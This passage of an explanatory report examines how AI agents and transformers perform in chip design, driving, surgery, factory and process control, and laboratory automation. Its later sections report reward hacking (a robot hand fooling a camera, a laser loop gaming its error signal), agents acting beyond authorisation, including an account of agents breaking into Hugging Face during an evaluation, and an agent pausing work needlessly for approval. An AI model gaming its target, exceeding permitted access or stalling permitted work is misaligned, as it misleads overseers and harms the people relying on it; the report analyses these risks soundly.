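| Network switch that also adds up data passing through it | 0.8 times | 4 hours | 23,000 simulated packets |
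| AES encryption core | 4 times | 48 hours | Standard examples and 100,000 random inputs |
| VerTQ, an accelerator for language models | 12 times | 80 hours | Data from a small language model |

VerTQ is the most interesting. It implements TurboQuant, a Google method that compresses the data a language model keeps in memory while it writes. Krishna and colleagues knew of no existing hardware for it, so the agent probably couldn't have copied a finished design. The agent worked from the original paper and a software version to produce a layout for a large FPGA. The tests ran in simulation, and connecting the design to a physical FPGA was left for later.

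The prompts show that people contributed more than the word "autonomously" suggests. For the 7-nanometre version of the encryption core, the user told the agent that the FPGA structure would be too slow and that it would need to divide parts of the circuit into many stages. The agent did this with many short pipeline stages, which takes skill. Krishna and colleagues present its choice of different structures for the two versions as notable, but the idea came from the user. The instructions for the network switch ran to more than a page.

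The agent also showed new weaknesses. It sometimes proposed complicated changes to the RTL when a different setting in the layout program would have solved the problem, and it could set itself unrealistic speed targets. When asked a simple question, such as how many arithmetic units a design contained, it might spend 20 minutes rereading the code before giving an answer it already had.

### What the software companies claim

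Cadence and Synopsys, two of the main suppliers of chip design software, now sell agents too. In September 2026 Synopsys announced Autopilot, a platform with seven specialised agents, which it planned to make generally available by the end of the year (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Cadence followed in October with Maestro, a set of language models trained further for chip design. Cadence claims up to 30% better results and up to five times the token efficiency of a general-purpose model (Downing, 2026, *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*).

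Those figures compare one AI model with another, so they could be accurate even if an engineering team without AI would have produced a better chip. "Up to" refers to the best case, so a typical customer may gain much less. The same caution applies to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*, in which an executive of the startup Cognichip describes cutting design time from months to days. The published speed-ups come from the companies that sell the tools or from their customers.

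A convincing test would give two similar teams the same specification and layout software, but give only one team an agent. It would count the hours each team takes to reach tape-out, including the time people spend reviewing the agent's work, and the faults in the manufactured chips. Such a test would be expensive, and few companies would want to publish their faults.

Cadence has one advantage over a general AI company. Its customers can run Maestro on their own computers and train it on their own designs. Since most good chip designs are secret, this training could give the models examples that public data doesn't contain.

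### A chip that OpenAI's models helped to design

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is a working accelerator for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. In June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) announced that it had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that OpenAI's models had sped up parts of the work. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* puts the usual time for a chip of this kind at two to three years.

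The comparison depends on the start date. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out. That is still very fast, but it is closer to two years than the nine-month figure is.

Mint's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño chip claims major AI speed boost* reports that, according to OpenAI, AI helped engineers explore different implementations, shorten the design and verification cycles, and improve arithmetic circuits. These uses are plausible because they resemble what Design Conductor does. However, OpenAI hasn't said how many months the models saved. Broadcom also brought long experience in turning designs into manufacturable chips. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as a sign that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit OpenAI's spending, its pragmatic decisions and an exceptionally strong team. We can't tell from one project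 how much each of these contributed.

Jalapeño seems to perform well. In August, OpenAI reported that it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the systems OpenAI chose for comparison. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but the numbers came from OpenAI. They also consider the comparison with Nvidia's Blackwell chips somewhat unfair, because Jalapeño will compete with the newer Rubin generation. According to Business Standard's *We made a chip and it is fast*, OpenAI was still running production qualification, the tests a chip must pass before large-scale use.

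Jalapeño is therefore good evidence that AI can contribute to a working chip when experienced engineers direct it, but not that a language model could have designed the chip alone.

### How fast can AI improve its own hardware?

If AI helps design better chips, and those chips run better AI, each improvement could speed up the next. OpenAI and Broadcom say the models OpenAI offers to users are already helping to improve the hardware for future models. Nvidia is doing something similar with its processors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026).

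The effect on the whole schedule depends on the work that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a chip takes 24 months from the first idea to use in data centres, and design takes 15 of them. If AI makes design five times faster, it takes 3 months. The other 9 months stay the same, so the total is 12 months, and the whole process is only twice as fast. The general rule, known as Amdahl's law, is

$$\text{overall speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

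where p is the share of the time that becomes faster and s is how many times faster it becomes. Here p is 15/24, or 0.625, and s is 5, so the formula gives 1/(0.375 + 0.125) = 2. Even if design took no time at all, the project would still need 9 months, which is about 2.7 times faster than before.

Jalapeño's schedule illustrates the limit on how much time faster design can save. Shan and colleagues date the start of the work to the middle of 2024, and OpenAI planned the first deployment for the end of 2026, roughly 30 months later. The period from initial design to tape-out took nine of those months. Eliminating that period entirely would have left about 21 months for hiring and planning, manufacturing, testing, and building the surrounding computers. After the first deployment, the factory still has to produce chips in quantity. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*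 (2026) reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026.

Krishna and colleagues are more optimistic about the part they hope to automate. They expect teams to reach tape-out in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36, and to explore many designs at once. Exploring more designs could matter more than saving time, because a company that can compare twenty complete designs in the time it once needed for one may end up with a better chip, even if the factory is no faster. Amdahl's law does not capture this benefit because it measures only time.

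Software can also improve much faster than hardware. Republic World's *We Made a Chip, and It Is Fast* reports that OpenAI used AI to adapt three more models to Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. Engineers can install such improvements on existing chips without waiting for a factory to make new ones. In the short term, this part of the feedback loop may matter more than faster chip design.

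### Errors that pass every test

A faster design process also creates pressure to spend less time on verification, and some errors are very hard to find. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, because five entries were missing from a table inside the chip. Intel estimated that the error affected about one in 9 billion random divisions. Replacing the processors cost the company $475 million.

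Design Conductor's adder shows why ordinary testing can miss such an error. The unit takes two 32-bit numbers, so it has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, or about 18 billion billion. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take 585 years. The agent ran 918,000 tests. If all had been random, they would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing an error as rare as the Pentium's. The agent also included cases that often cause errors in arithmetic units, which improves the odds, but only for the kinds of error people have anticipated.

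Random tests work very well for other circuits. The encryption core, for example, looks up values in many copies of a table with 256 entries. If one copy contained a wrong entry, each random input would have about a 1 in 256 chance of using it, so 100,000 inputs would use it about 390 times. The number of tests means little unless we know how rare an error could be.

Tests are also less reliable when the same language model writes both the circuit and the tests, because it can misread the specification the same way both times and the faulty circuit will pass. Krishna and colleagues reduced this risk by checking VerCore against Spike and the encryption core against an established software library. VerTQ was harder to check because it deliberately uses less precise arithmetic than the software it imitates. Small differences were normal, so the agent had to decide whether each one was an acceptable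 loss of precision or a sign of an error. It found an error in its circuit for calculating exponentials and replaced that circuit. But the full test covered only 64 tokens of text, because Verkor had too few servers to run the more demanding case it mentions, 32,000 tokens.

Comparing answers can't reveal every flaw. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in most modern processors. The processors calculated the correct results, but tiny differences in timing let one program extract secret data from another. An encryption circuit can similarly leak its key through its power consumption while producing correct output.

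Chip companies have a stronger method for some of these problems, called formal verification. It proves mathematically that a circuit meets a stated property for every possible input. It works well for small units such as adders, but the calculations become too large when the circuit is a whole processor, and a proof covers only the properties that someone has written down. A language model could help by proposing properties and writing proofs, since a separate program can check each proof.

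Physical tests are valuable too, but slower, so designers run fewer of them. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents improved a simple processor while a person set the goals and approved the work. The agents' recorded tests were 115 simulations, 40 FPGA layouts and 4 runs on the physical board.

Krishna and colleagues say human review is the main bottleneck in their work. The only remedy they have found is for designers to think through the limits on speed, power and area before the agent starts. That saves a reviewer from rejecting a finished design because it is too large or too slow, but it doesn't help find a rare wrong answer.

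## Which physical domains are likely to come next?

Transformers have done much better in some parts of robotics, laboratory work and chip design than in others. The differences suggest five conditions that favour a domain:

1. Many recorded actions exist. Chemists could train a model on hundreds of thousands of published reactions, whereas robot developers have to pay people to demonstrate movements.
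2. A programmable interface exists. A laboratory machine accepts written commands for moving liquids, but no ready-made command tells a robot how to pick up an unfamiliar cup.
3. An automatic checker can judge the outcome. A simulator can find a wrong output in a small circuit within seconds, while the A-Lab's software couldn't reliably tell which material it had made.
4. Trials are cheap to repeat. One plate in Ginkgo's laboratory tests 78 mixtures, but after each attempt in a kitchen somebody has to put the cup back.
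5. A single failure is tolerable. A bad mixture wastes a few wells on a plate, and a bad chip can waste tens of millions of dollars.

This list is an inference from those three cases, not an established theory. The conditions can partly make up for one another. For instance, a model with a good checker and cheap trials can learn from its own attempts, so it needs fewer recordings. The first condition matters most for models that output movements directly, and the second for language models that operate tools.

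### Driving

Driving is the furthest along. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, offered driverless rides in 14 American cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It completed 1,528,823 rides in California that month, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

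EMMA, the best-known model in Waymo's research papers, isn't the one that carries these passengers. Published in 2024, it builds on Google's Gemini and turns camera images directly into a planned path, much as a VLA turns them into arm movements. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that EMMA had poor spatial reasoning and cost a lot to run. A model that writes its answer token by token may also respond too late when someone steps out from behind a parked car. Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, called a design like EMMA "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

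Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a more cautious design for the cars themselves. One network combines images with radar and laser measurements to locate objects quickly. A slower network, which Waymo trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn round when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lanes beside it are clear. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. Separate onboard software then checks the path. The full networks are too large for a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

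The burning vehicle example shows how knowledge from text and pictures might help a driver. Waymo doesn't report testing the same system without Gemini, so we don't know how large the benefit is.

Other companies rely more heavily on a single network. Wayve, a British startup, trains one transformer-based model for the whole driving task, and Tesla has moved in the same direction. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025), a research model for other developers to build on, writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. None of these companies had a driverless service comparable to Waymo's in early 2026. Tesla had started a robotaxi service in Austin, but Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that the company lacked the permits for fully driverless operation in California.

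Driving meets the first and fourth conditions unusually well. Waymo's cars now record far more miles on their own than its human drivers ever did, and Waymo (2026) says its software has also driven billions of miles in simulation. The fifth condition is harder to meet because a single mistake can kill someone. But a car can usually slow down or stop when its predictions are uncertain, which makes many mistakes less dangerous.

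It takes an enormous amount of driving to prove that a car is safe. If a car has a constant chance r of causing a death in each mile, the chance of n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, we need that chance to be at most 5%:

$$(1-r)^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\gtrsim \frac{3}{r}$$

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to American roads, where people die at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that Waymo had passed 170 million miles by December 2025. That was enough for Waymo to report at least 80% fewer crashes than human drivers in three categories, including crashes with serious injuries, but not enough to establish how its death rate compares with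 theirs.

The cars don't drive entirely without human help either. From July to September 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped its Californian cars 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter. Hubbard also reports 201 collisions, down from 291, although the cars drove 18% further. The count includes the slightest contact.

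### Surgery

A surgical robot such as Intuitive's da Vinci already turns a surgeon's hand movements into commands, so each operation could serve as a demonstration for training a model. But privacy rules and closed systems make most of this data unavailable.

The best-known result comes from a robot that worked on pig gallbladders. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one network to write instructions and another to turn them into movements. When the robot makes a mistake, the first network can write a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". To teach it this, people deliberately put the robot in bad positions and then demonstrated how to recover, which helps keep errors from adding up. According to the project page, the training data consisted of about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders.

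The robot then clipped and cut the right tubes on all eight gallbladders in the test without human help, which is impressive for a long sequence of delicate steps. But eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%, and the organs were outside the body, so they didn't bleed or move with the animal's breathing. Surgeons injure the main bile duct in very roughly 1 of every 250 gallbladder removals. Researchers would need about 750 operations in a row without such an injury to show that a robot does no worse, according to the same formula used for driving.

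Stitching has gone less well. In earlier tests on a benchmark called SutureBot, a small transformer trained only on surgical demonstrations clearly outperformed OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T N1. General pretraining on pictures, text and ordinary robot tasks was therefore no substitute for surgical data. In response, *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pooled 780 hours of recordings from more than 50 institutions. That is far more than the largest earlier collection, which had about 20 hours, but far less than the 10,000 or so hours of ordinary robot data used to train π0.

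Nelson and colleagues trained GR00T N1.6 further on most of this data and called the result GR00T-H. On a silicone pad, it completed 5 of 20 sutures from picking up the needle to tying the knot. The original GR00T, the small transformer and a world action model completed none. With the full set of practice demonstrations, GR00T-H succeeded at about 73% of individual tasks, compared with 50% for the small transformer and 37% for the original GR00T. So pretraining does seem to help once it includes enough surgical data.

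On pork belly, GR00T-H averaged a 64% success rate across the 29 steps of a suture. Each knot-tying step succeeded in all ten attempts, but the two thread-cutting steps succeeded in only 2 and 3 out of 10. If the steps were independent, those two alone would limit the success rate for a complete suture to 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. Including the other weak steps listed in the paper would lower it to roughly 1 in 4,500. GR00T-H also can't detect torn tissue or a patient who moves.

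*The surgeon's third hand* (CUHK, 2025) announces a robotic system from the Chinese University of Hong Kong that carried out several surgical tasks in live animals using only camera images. Such trials are much closer to real surgery, but each one is expensive and raises ethical questions, so researchers can't run thousands.

Simulation helps only partly. *SurgVLA-Bench* (2026) introduces what it calls the first benchmark for surgical VLAs. Its simulated tasks range from single movements to parts of operations. A simulator can check whether a needle reached its target, but not whether a wound will heal. Nelson and colleagues also built a video model that predicts the result of a robot's movements, but its images were less accurate for real tissue than for practice materials.

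Surgical autonomy already exists. *Surgery 4.0* points out that lasers reshape the cornea and robots mill bone for implants by following a programmed plan while a surgeon supervises. In both tasks, someone can specify the desired shape beforehand. A fixed plan is not enough for soft tissue, because it moves when an instrument touches it.

Most surgical robots cleared in the US do very little alone. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed those that the Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, 86% of cleared robots leave every movement to the surgeon, and 6% can carry out whole tasks under supervision.

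### Programming factory machines

A computer-controlled milling machine follows a program in a language called G-code. These three lines cut a straight groove:

```
G00 X50 Y20 Z5
G01 Z-2 F100
G01 X80 F300
```

The first line moves the tool quickly to a point 5 millimetres above the metal. The second lowers it 2 millimetres into the metal at 100 millimetres a minute, and the third cuts sideways at 300 millimetres a minute. If a language model wrote G00 instead of G01 in the last line, the machine would drive the tool through the metal at full speed and probably break the tool.

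The code that controls a metal-cutting machine is text, so a language model can write it without learning to control movement. Software can simulate the tool's path and catch many collisions before anyone cuts metal. The simulation can't check whether the part is clamped tightly or the operator has fitted the right tool, so engineers often run a new program in the air above the part first.

Conveyors, pumps and presses usually depend on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment on and off. In *LLM4PLC* (2024), Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues connected a language model that writes PLC code to a compiler and a program that checks the code against formal rules. The share of successful programs rose from 47% to 72%. A 28% failure rate would be unacceptable on a running production line, but it matters less in a tool that drafts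 code, because the same checks can reject many of the failures.

Siemens already sells an assistant that drafts PLC code for engineers, and Buntz mentions that Microsoft has explored using ChatGPT to write control code for drones and robot arms. The main weakness is the first condition, because factories have many working programs but rarely publish them. A company might get much better results by training a model on its own programs, as Cadence's customers may with their chip designs.

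### Chemical plants and power grids

Neural networks have controlled industrial processes for several years, mostly without transformers. In 2018 Google let a system developed with DeepMind adjust the cooling in some of its data centres directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of possible settings and chose those that should use the least energy. The ordinary control system checked each setting against safety limits. Google reported energy savings of about 30%. A later trial by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) in two commercial buildings saved 9% and 13%. These figures are probably a better guide to what other building owners can expect.

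In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that a system trained by reinforcement learning had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. It controlled the valves of a distillation column, which experienced operators had adjusted by hand. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the plant had adopted the system permanently. The trial shows that a learned policy can do this work for weeks, but the trial covered only one section of one plant.

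This job may not need a transformer. A process controller usually reads a few dozen numbers and changes a few settings, so a small network or a conventional controller may be enough. Speed can also rule out a large model. When DeepMind controlled the hot plasma in a Swiss fusion experiment in 2022, its network sent new commands to the magnets 10,000 times a second. π0 would take about 460 times as long as the interval between those commands just to process its input. A language model is more likely to be useful one level above such a controller, where it could read maintenance records, diagnose a fault or suggest new targets.

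Power grids have good simulators, because engineers can calculate how electricity will flow if a line fails. RTE, the company that operates France's transmission grid, has used one to run competitions in which AI systems try to prevent overloads by rerouting power. Several did well, but this is weak evidence that they could manage a real grid, where sensors fail and the rarest emergencies matter most. In 2003 a blackout in the United States and Canada cut power to about 50 million people, partly because a software fault had disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room. An operator can't switch off a country's grid whenever a model is unsure, so models are likely to advise people long before they act alone.

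### How the domains compare

| Domain | Recorded actions | Programmable interface | Automatic checker | Cheap trials | Tolerable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Very many, but private | Yes, for the developer | Fairly good | In simulation | No, but the car can usually stop |
| Factory programs | Many, but private | Yes | Good for code and collisions | Yes | Usually |
| Process control | Many at each plant | Yes | Good for anything a sensor measures | In simulation | Within safety limits |
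| Power grids | Many, but few emergencies | Yes | Good in simulation | In simulation | No |
| Surgery | Few | Yes, but often closed | Poor | No | Rarely |

Driving comes first if we rank the domains by how soon transformers are likely to do much of the work with little supervision, because this is already happening. Waymo had the money to collect its own data, build its own simulator and work on the problem for more than a decade. Factory programming comes second, though it would come first if we judged by the conditions alone. I expect it to spread faster than driving because it needs no new machines, but engineers will probably keep approving the programs for some time.

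Process control comes third, mainly because a transformer would add less to what smaller networks and conventional controllers already do. Surgery is fourth. Robots can already do some steps on dead tissue, and a shortage of surgeons gives hospitals a reason to automate more. Power grids come last because one failure could affect millions of people, although the technical problem may be easier than in surgery.

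The order changes if we ask what companies can sell or what regulators allow. A program that drafts code for factory machines was much easier to build than a driverless car, and both are now on sale. California allows Waymo's cars to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, while a typical factory still has an engineer check the code. No regulator has to approve each program, so the factory's managers can decide how much to check. In surgery, regulators have accepted lasers that follow a fixed plan, while more flexible learned policies remain in the laboratory.

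### What researchers expect

Forecasts for physical work differ by many years. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said in September 2025 that his median estimate for robots that can run a household was about five years. Ken Goldberg had said a few weeks earlier that he didn't expect humanoid robots to reach human-level skill within ten years. In January 2026 Rodney Brooks predicted that robots in practical use would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

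Much of the disagreement is about data. Levine expects robots to improve quickly once they are useful enough to collect data while they work. Goldberg and Brooks are more doubtful because of the data gap and the lack of touch data. Robots' low success rates on unfamiliar tasks in 2026 fit the slower forecasts better, but Levine's date is still several years away.

In April 2025, Elon Musk, whose company Tesla builds humanoid robots, predicted that robots would surpass the best human surgeons within about five years. Neither SRT-H nor GR00T-H comes close to supporting this date. After the SRT-H results, *The Guardian* reported that trials on people could begin within a decade. That timeline seems more plausible for trials of a few supervised steps.

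Driving shows that a correct forecast about a technology can still get the date wrong. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project, hoped that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. The project had begun in 2009 but didn't open driverless rides to the public until 2020, when the boy was already old enough to drive, and then only in part of Phoenix. It took another six years to reach 14 cities. Surgery could take longer still, because researchers can't collect millions of trials.

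Some observations would justify changing the ranking:

| Domain | Would move it up | Would move it down |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Remote help per mile falls as Waymo enters new cities | A serious fault shared by the whole fleet leads a regulator to withdraw permits |
| Factory programs | Outside tests show that most programs make a correct part on the first run, with no edits | Programs that pass simulation often damage real machines |
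| Process control | One pretrained model beats well-tuned controllers at several unfamiliar plants | Savings disappear when the comparison is with a good conventional controller |
| Power grids | An operator lets a model act alone for months in ordinary conditions | Models fail when real sensors give wrong readings |
| Surgery | A robot completes hundreds of procedures in live animals and copes with bleeding | Cutting and other delicate steps stay unreliable despite much more data |

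An accident has already set back one self-driving car company. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the road. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

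## What goes wrong when a model is connected to machines that act without a person checking?

A driverless car usually comes from one company, which tests everything between the camera and the brakes. A laboratory that connects a language model to its own machines has to join parts from several makers, and a mistake in any of them can spoil an experiment or break something. Take a model that runs an experiment overnight and wants to move 50 microlitres of protein solution from one well to another:

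| Part | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the action and writes the command | It picks the wrong well, or confuses microlitres with millilitres |
| Protocol | Carries the command to the device and brings back a reply | The reply gets lost |
| Driver | Turns the command into the device's own signals, and can refuse it | It converts a unit wrongly, or uses a limit that someone entered incorrectly |
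| Device | Moves the liquid | The pipette tip clogs, or there is no plate |
| Sensor | Measures the result | It mistakes a bubble for liquid, or returns an old reading |

A lost reply can cause a machine to carry out the same command twice. The model can't distinguish a lost reply from a lost command, so it may send the command again. Sending "set the temperature to 37 degrees" twice does no harm, but sending "add 50 microlitres" twice puts 100 microlitres in the well. Engineers can prevent this by numbering the commands, so that the driver ignores any command it has already carried out.

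One part can also hide a fault in another. If the tip clogs and the sensor measures only whether the pump ran, the driver will report success. The model then plans its next step as if the liquid were there.

### A common driver for laboratory machines

On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared way for AI agents to operate physical devices. It grew out of work with Janelia, a research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Laboratories often spend weeks writing software to connect instruments from different makers, and Anthropic hopes to cut that time to hours or minutes.

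The central part is a standard driver with two basic kinds of command. A "read" command gets a value, such as the current temperature, and a "write" command sets one. Each device also provides a description of itself in a common format, so an agent can find it on the network without a special translation program.

An agent needs information that the device's code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users can write this information into the driver in ordinary language or provide it by answering an agent's questions. The driver uses it to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which limits the driver will enforce.

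A heater's file might give an allowed range of 4 to 95 degrees and mention that plastic lids soften above 80. The driver can refuse a target of 120 degrees whatever the model outputs, but the note about lids helps only if the model takes it into account. If a user enters the upper limit as 950 instead of 95, the driver will enforce the wrong limit.

An agent can send commands through the Model Context Protocol (Anthropic's standard for connecting models to software), through a command line, or in code files. A code file can chain many commands, which the devices carry out without the model reasoning at each step. This suits long or fast operations, and a person can read the file beforehand. But if conditions change while the program runs, it can respond only in ways its code covers.

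Outsiders can't yet examine the standard. *Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis by the consultancy noze, reports that two days after the announcement the standard had no public specification, no compliance tests and no written security model. The results below come from Anthropic and its partners.

### When the model doesn't know the physics

The biotechnology company Genentech had Claude automate a standard measurement of protein concentration, using a machine that dispenses liquids, a robot arm and a plate reader. Claude had to find good pipetting speeds, and it chose about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for a thicker protein solution. Genentech's experts considered both reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip.

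Bubbles caused more trouble because they change how much liquid the pipette draws up, disrupt the level sensors and distort the final measurement. When Claude met an error caused by bubbles, it tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and produced more foam. According to Buntz (2026) in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, Claude mistook the problem for a software failure, and human experts had to step in. Once they explained the cause, Claude moved to a clean well and mixed less for the rest of the run.

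Retrying makes sense in programming because a failed request often changes nothing, but a failed physical action can change the sample, leaving it in worse condition for the second attempt. The model's training data probably included plenty about foam, but the model didn't apply that information to the error message.

Another partner, Tetsuwan Scientific, handled a similar problem better. After a camera detected bubbles in a tube, the system looked for other equipment on the network and messaged a person on Slack to suggest spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge. The camera gave the system direct evidence of a physical problem, whereas Genentech's agent had to infer the cause from an error.

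Models do worse when they have to control movement. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), general language models controlled a simulated robot arm in kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO. They received new images and force readings after every movement but completed only 0 to 5.5% of the tasks. Newer models were usually better at reaching and grasping objects, but when invisible walls blocked a four-legged robot's path to a visible goal, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3%, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6.

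### A laser that only looked locked

QuEra builds quantum computers that use lasers to control atoms. One of these lasers has to hold its frequency to about one part in a trillion. According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), a disturbance can knock it into a different stable state, where it appears locked but has the wrong frequency. A program that relies on the ordinary lock signal would report success even though the computer couldn't work properly.

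Four specialists had written a recovery script by hand. It succeeded 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt, noze reports. QuEra then let Claude experiment on a live test system worth about $700,000. Separate copies of Claude proposed an improvement, wrote it into the script, ran it on the laser and studied the log. They repeated this hundreds of times overnight.

The old script followed a fixed sequence. Claude's version reads the instruments, identifies the kind of disturbance, and makes only the adjustments that can help. It reports success only if the lock signal is good and a separate measurement confirms the wavelength.

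QuEra then tested the script 700 times, 100 for each of seven kinds of disturbance, without giving it any information about which one had occurred. The script recovered the laser 695 times (99.3%). Recovery took between 0.9 and 14 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for an expert. QuEra (2026) attributes the five failures to a condition of the test equipment, and the script did not report success in any of them.

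The engineers chose which disturbances to create, so the test can't show how the script handles faults they hadn't thought of. But the laser also lost its frequency 43 times on its own during the project, in a laboratory where people were walking around, and the system recovered every time. The 700 trials also produced no false reports of success, although by the formula used earlier for driving, the true rate of false reports could be as high as 0.4%.

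Claude wasn't involved when the final script ran, so the result is strong evidence that a language model can write a good control program when it can test its ideas on real equipment, but it doesn't measure how safely a model controls a machine live. People also reviewed each step of development. QuEra's laser specialist more than once stopped the agent from pursuing something that looked right but was wrong. Claude also couldn't diagnose faults in the physical hardware.

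The separate wavelength measurement is the part of the design that would be most useful in other machines. Two sensors that measure different quantities are less likely to be wrong together than two programs that read the same sensor, because if that sensor is faulty, both programs will get the same wrong reading.

A simple plausibility check can also help. In an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, an agent measured how a sample responded to different concentrations. The results fitted the expected curve poorly because the highest concentration was beyond the useful range. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and ran the experiment again.

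### Improving the number instead of the result

An agent that works unattended needs a measurable target, and it may reach that target in ways its designers did not intend. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using people's judgements of short videos as the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which earned reward because it looked like a grasp.

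The same thing can happen with a sensor. A feedback loop that steadies a laser compares the laser's frequency with a reference and corrects the difference, called the error signal. If the detector adds noise, a strong loop may pass that noise on to the laser. The error signal then shrinks even though the light gets worse.

QuEra guarded against this when it had Claude adjust the 12 settings of such a loop. Over 16 hours without supervision, Claude reduced the error signal it was trying to minimize from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts. A specialist then tuned the laser again without seeing Claude's settings, and the team compared both versions on an instrument that had not been used in the tuning.

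On that instrument, one measure of the laser's frequency spread was 21 kilohertz with Claude's settings and 58 with the specialist's, an improvement by a factor of 2.8 rather than ten. The two measures don't have to change in proportion, and the specialist's second attempt may have differed from the first. The two versions performed equally well over most of the range. Claude's advantage came from suppressing a vibration near 220 kilohertz that the usual instruments don't show. The laser also stayed locked throughout a test of about 19 hours. At the earlier rate of 1.6 interruptions an hour, it would have lost its lock about 30 times.

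A target can also leave out the supplies and equipment wear an experiment involves. If a laboratory rewards an agent only for protein yield, the agent may use up a scarce ingredient or run a pump until it wears out. The operator has to measure supply use and equipment wear too, or limit them separately.

### Doing more than anyone allowed

An agent may take an action that helps it finish its job but that nobody authorised. Suppose it needs a heater, and another team has set the only one with free space to a different temperature. If the agent tries to change the setting, a check on temperature alone would accept the command, because the new temperature is within the device's limits. Preventing this requires rules about which agent may use which device, and when.

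The clearest evidence of such behaviour comes from software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity evaluation. A standard that makes every device easy to find also gives an agent more devices it could misuse, unless the owner restricts access.

QuEra had the opposite problem. Claude often stopped to ask for approval before actions that seemed even slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle all night. The team preferred this to an agent that wasn't cautious enough. That makes sense for expensive equipment, but a company that wants its machines to work overnight will be tempted to stop the agent from asking.

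### How many errors remain after checking?

The GPT-5 project at Ginkgo tested about 36,000 mixtures. Suppose a project of that size involves one operation per mixture, and the model gets 99.9% of them right. A separate checker catches 95% of the errors:

$$36{,}000\times0.001=36\ \text{errors},\qquad 36\times0.05=1.8\ \text{left after checking}$$

If the remaining errors are independent, the chance that the project has none is about 17%, so even a very reliable model with a good checker will usually leave at least one error.

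The calculation assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch every error. Suppose 12 of the 36 errors come from a mistaken assumption that is also built into the checker. It catches none of those and 95% of the other 24, which leaves 12 + 1.2 = 13.2 errors, more than seven times the 1.8 that would otherwise remain. This can easily happen, as it can in chip design, when the same language model writes both the commands and the tests, or when both are based on the same incorrect manual.

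Errors also tend to come in groups. GPT-5's mistake with units, for example, spoiled a whole plate of mixtures. The arithmetic leaves out both this grouping and the compounding described earlier.

A stricter checker can also raise more false alarms. If it wrongly rejects 1% of the correct operations, it will stop the work about 360 times over six months, or about twice a day. Staff may then start to dismiss the alarms without looking.

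These totals matter less than how much harm each error can do. Thirty-six spoiled wells out of 36,000 would hardly affect the research, but a single wrong movement by a robot arm could crush someone's hand. Dangerous operations need protection that doesn't depend on the model being right.

### Limits, dry runs and emergency stops

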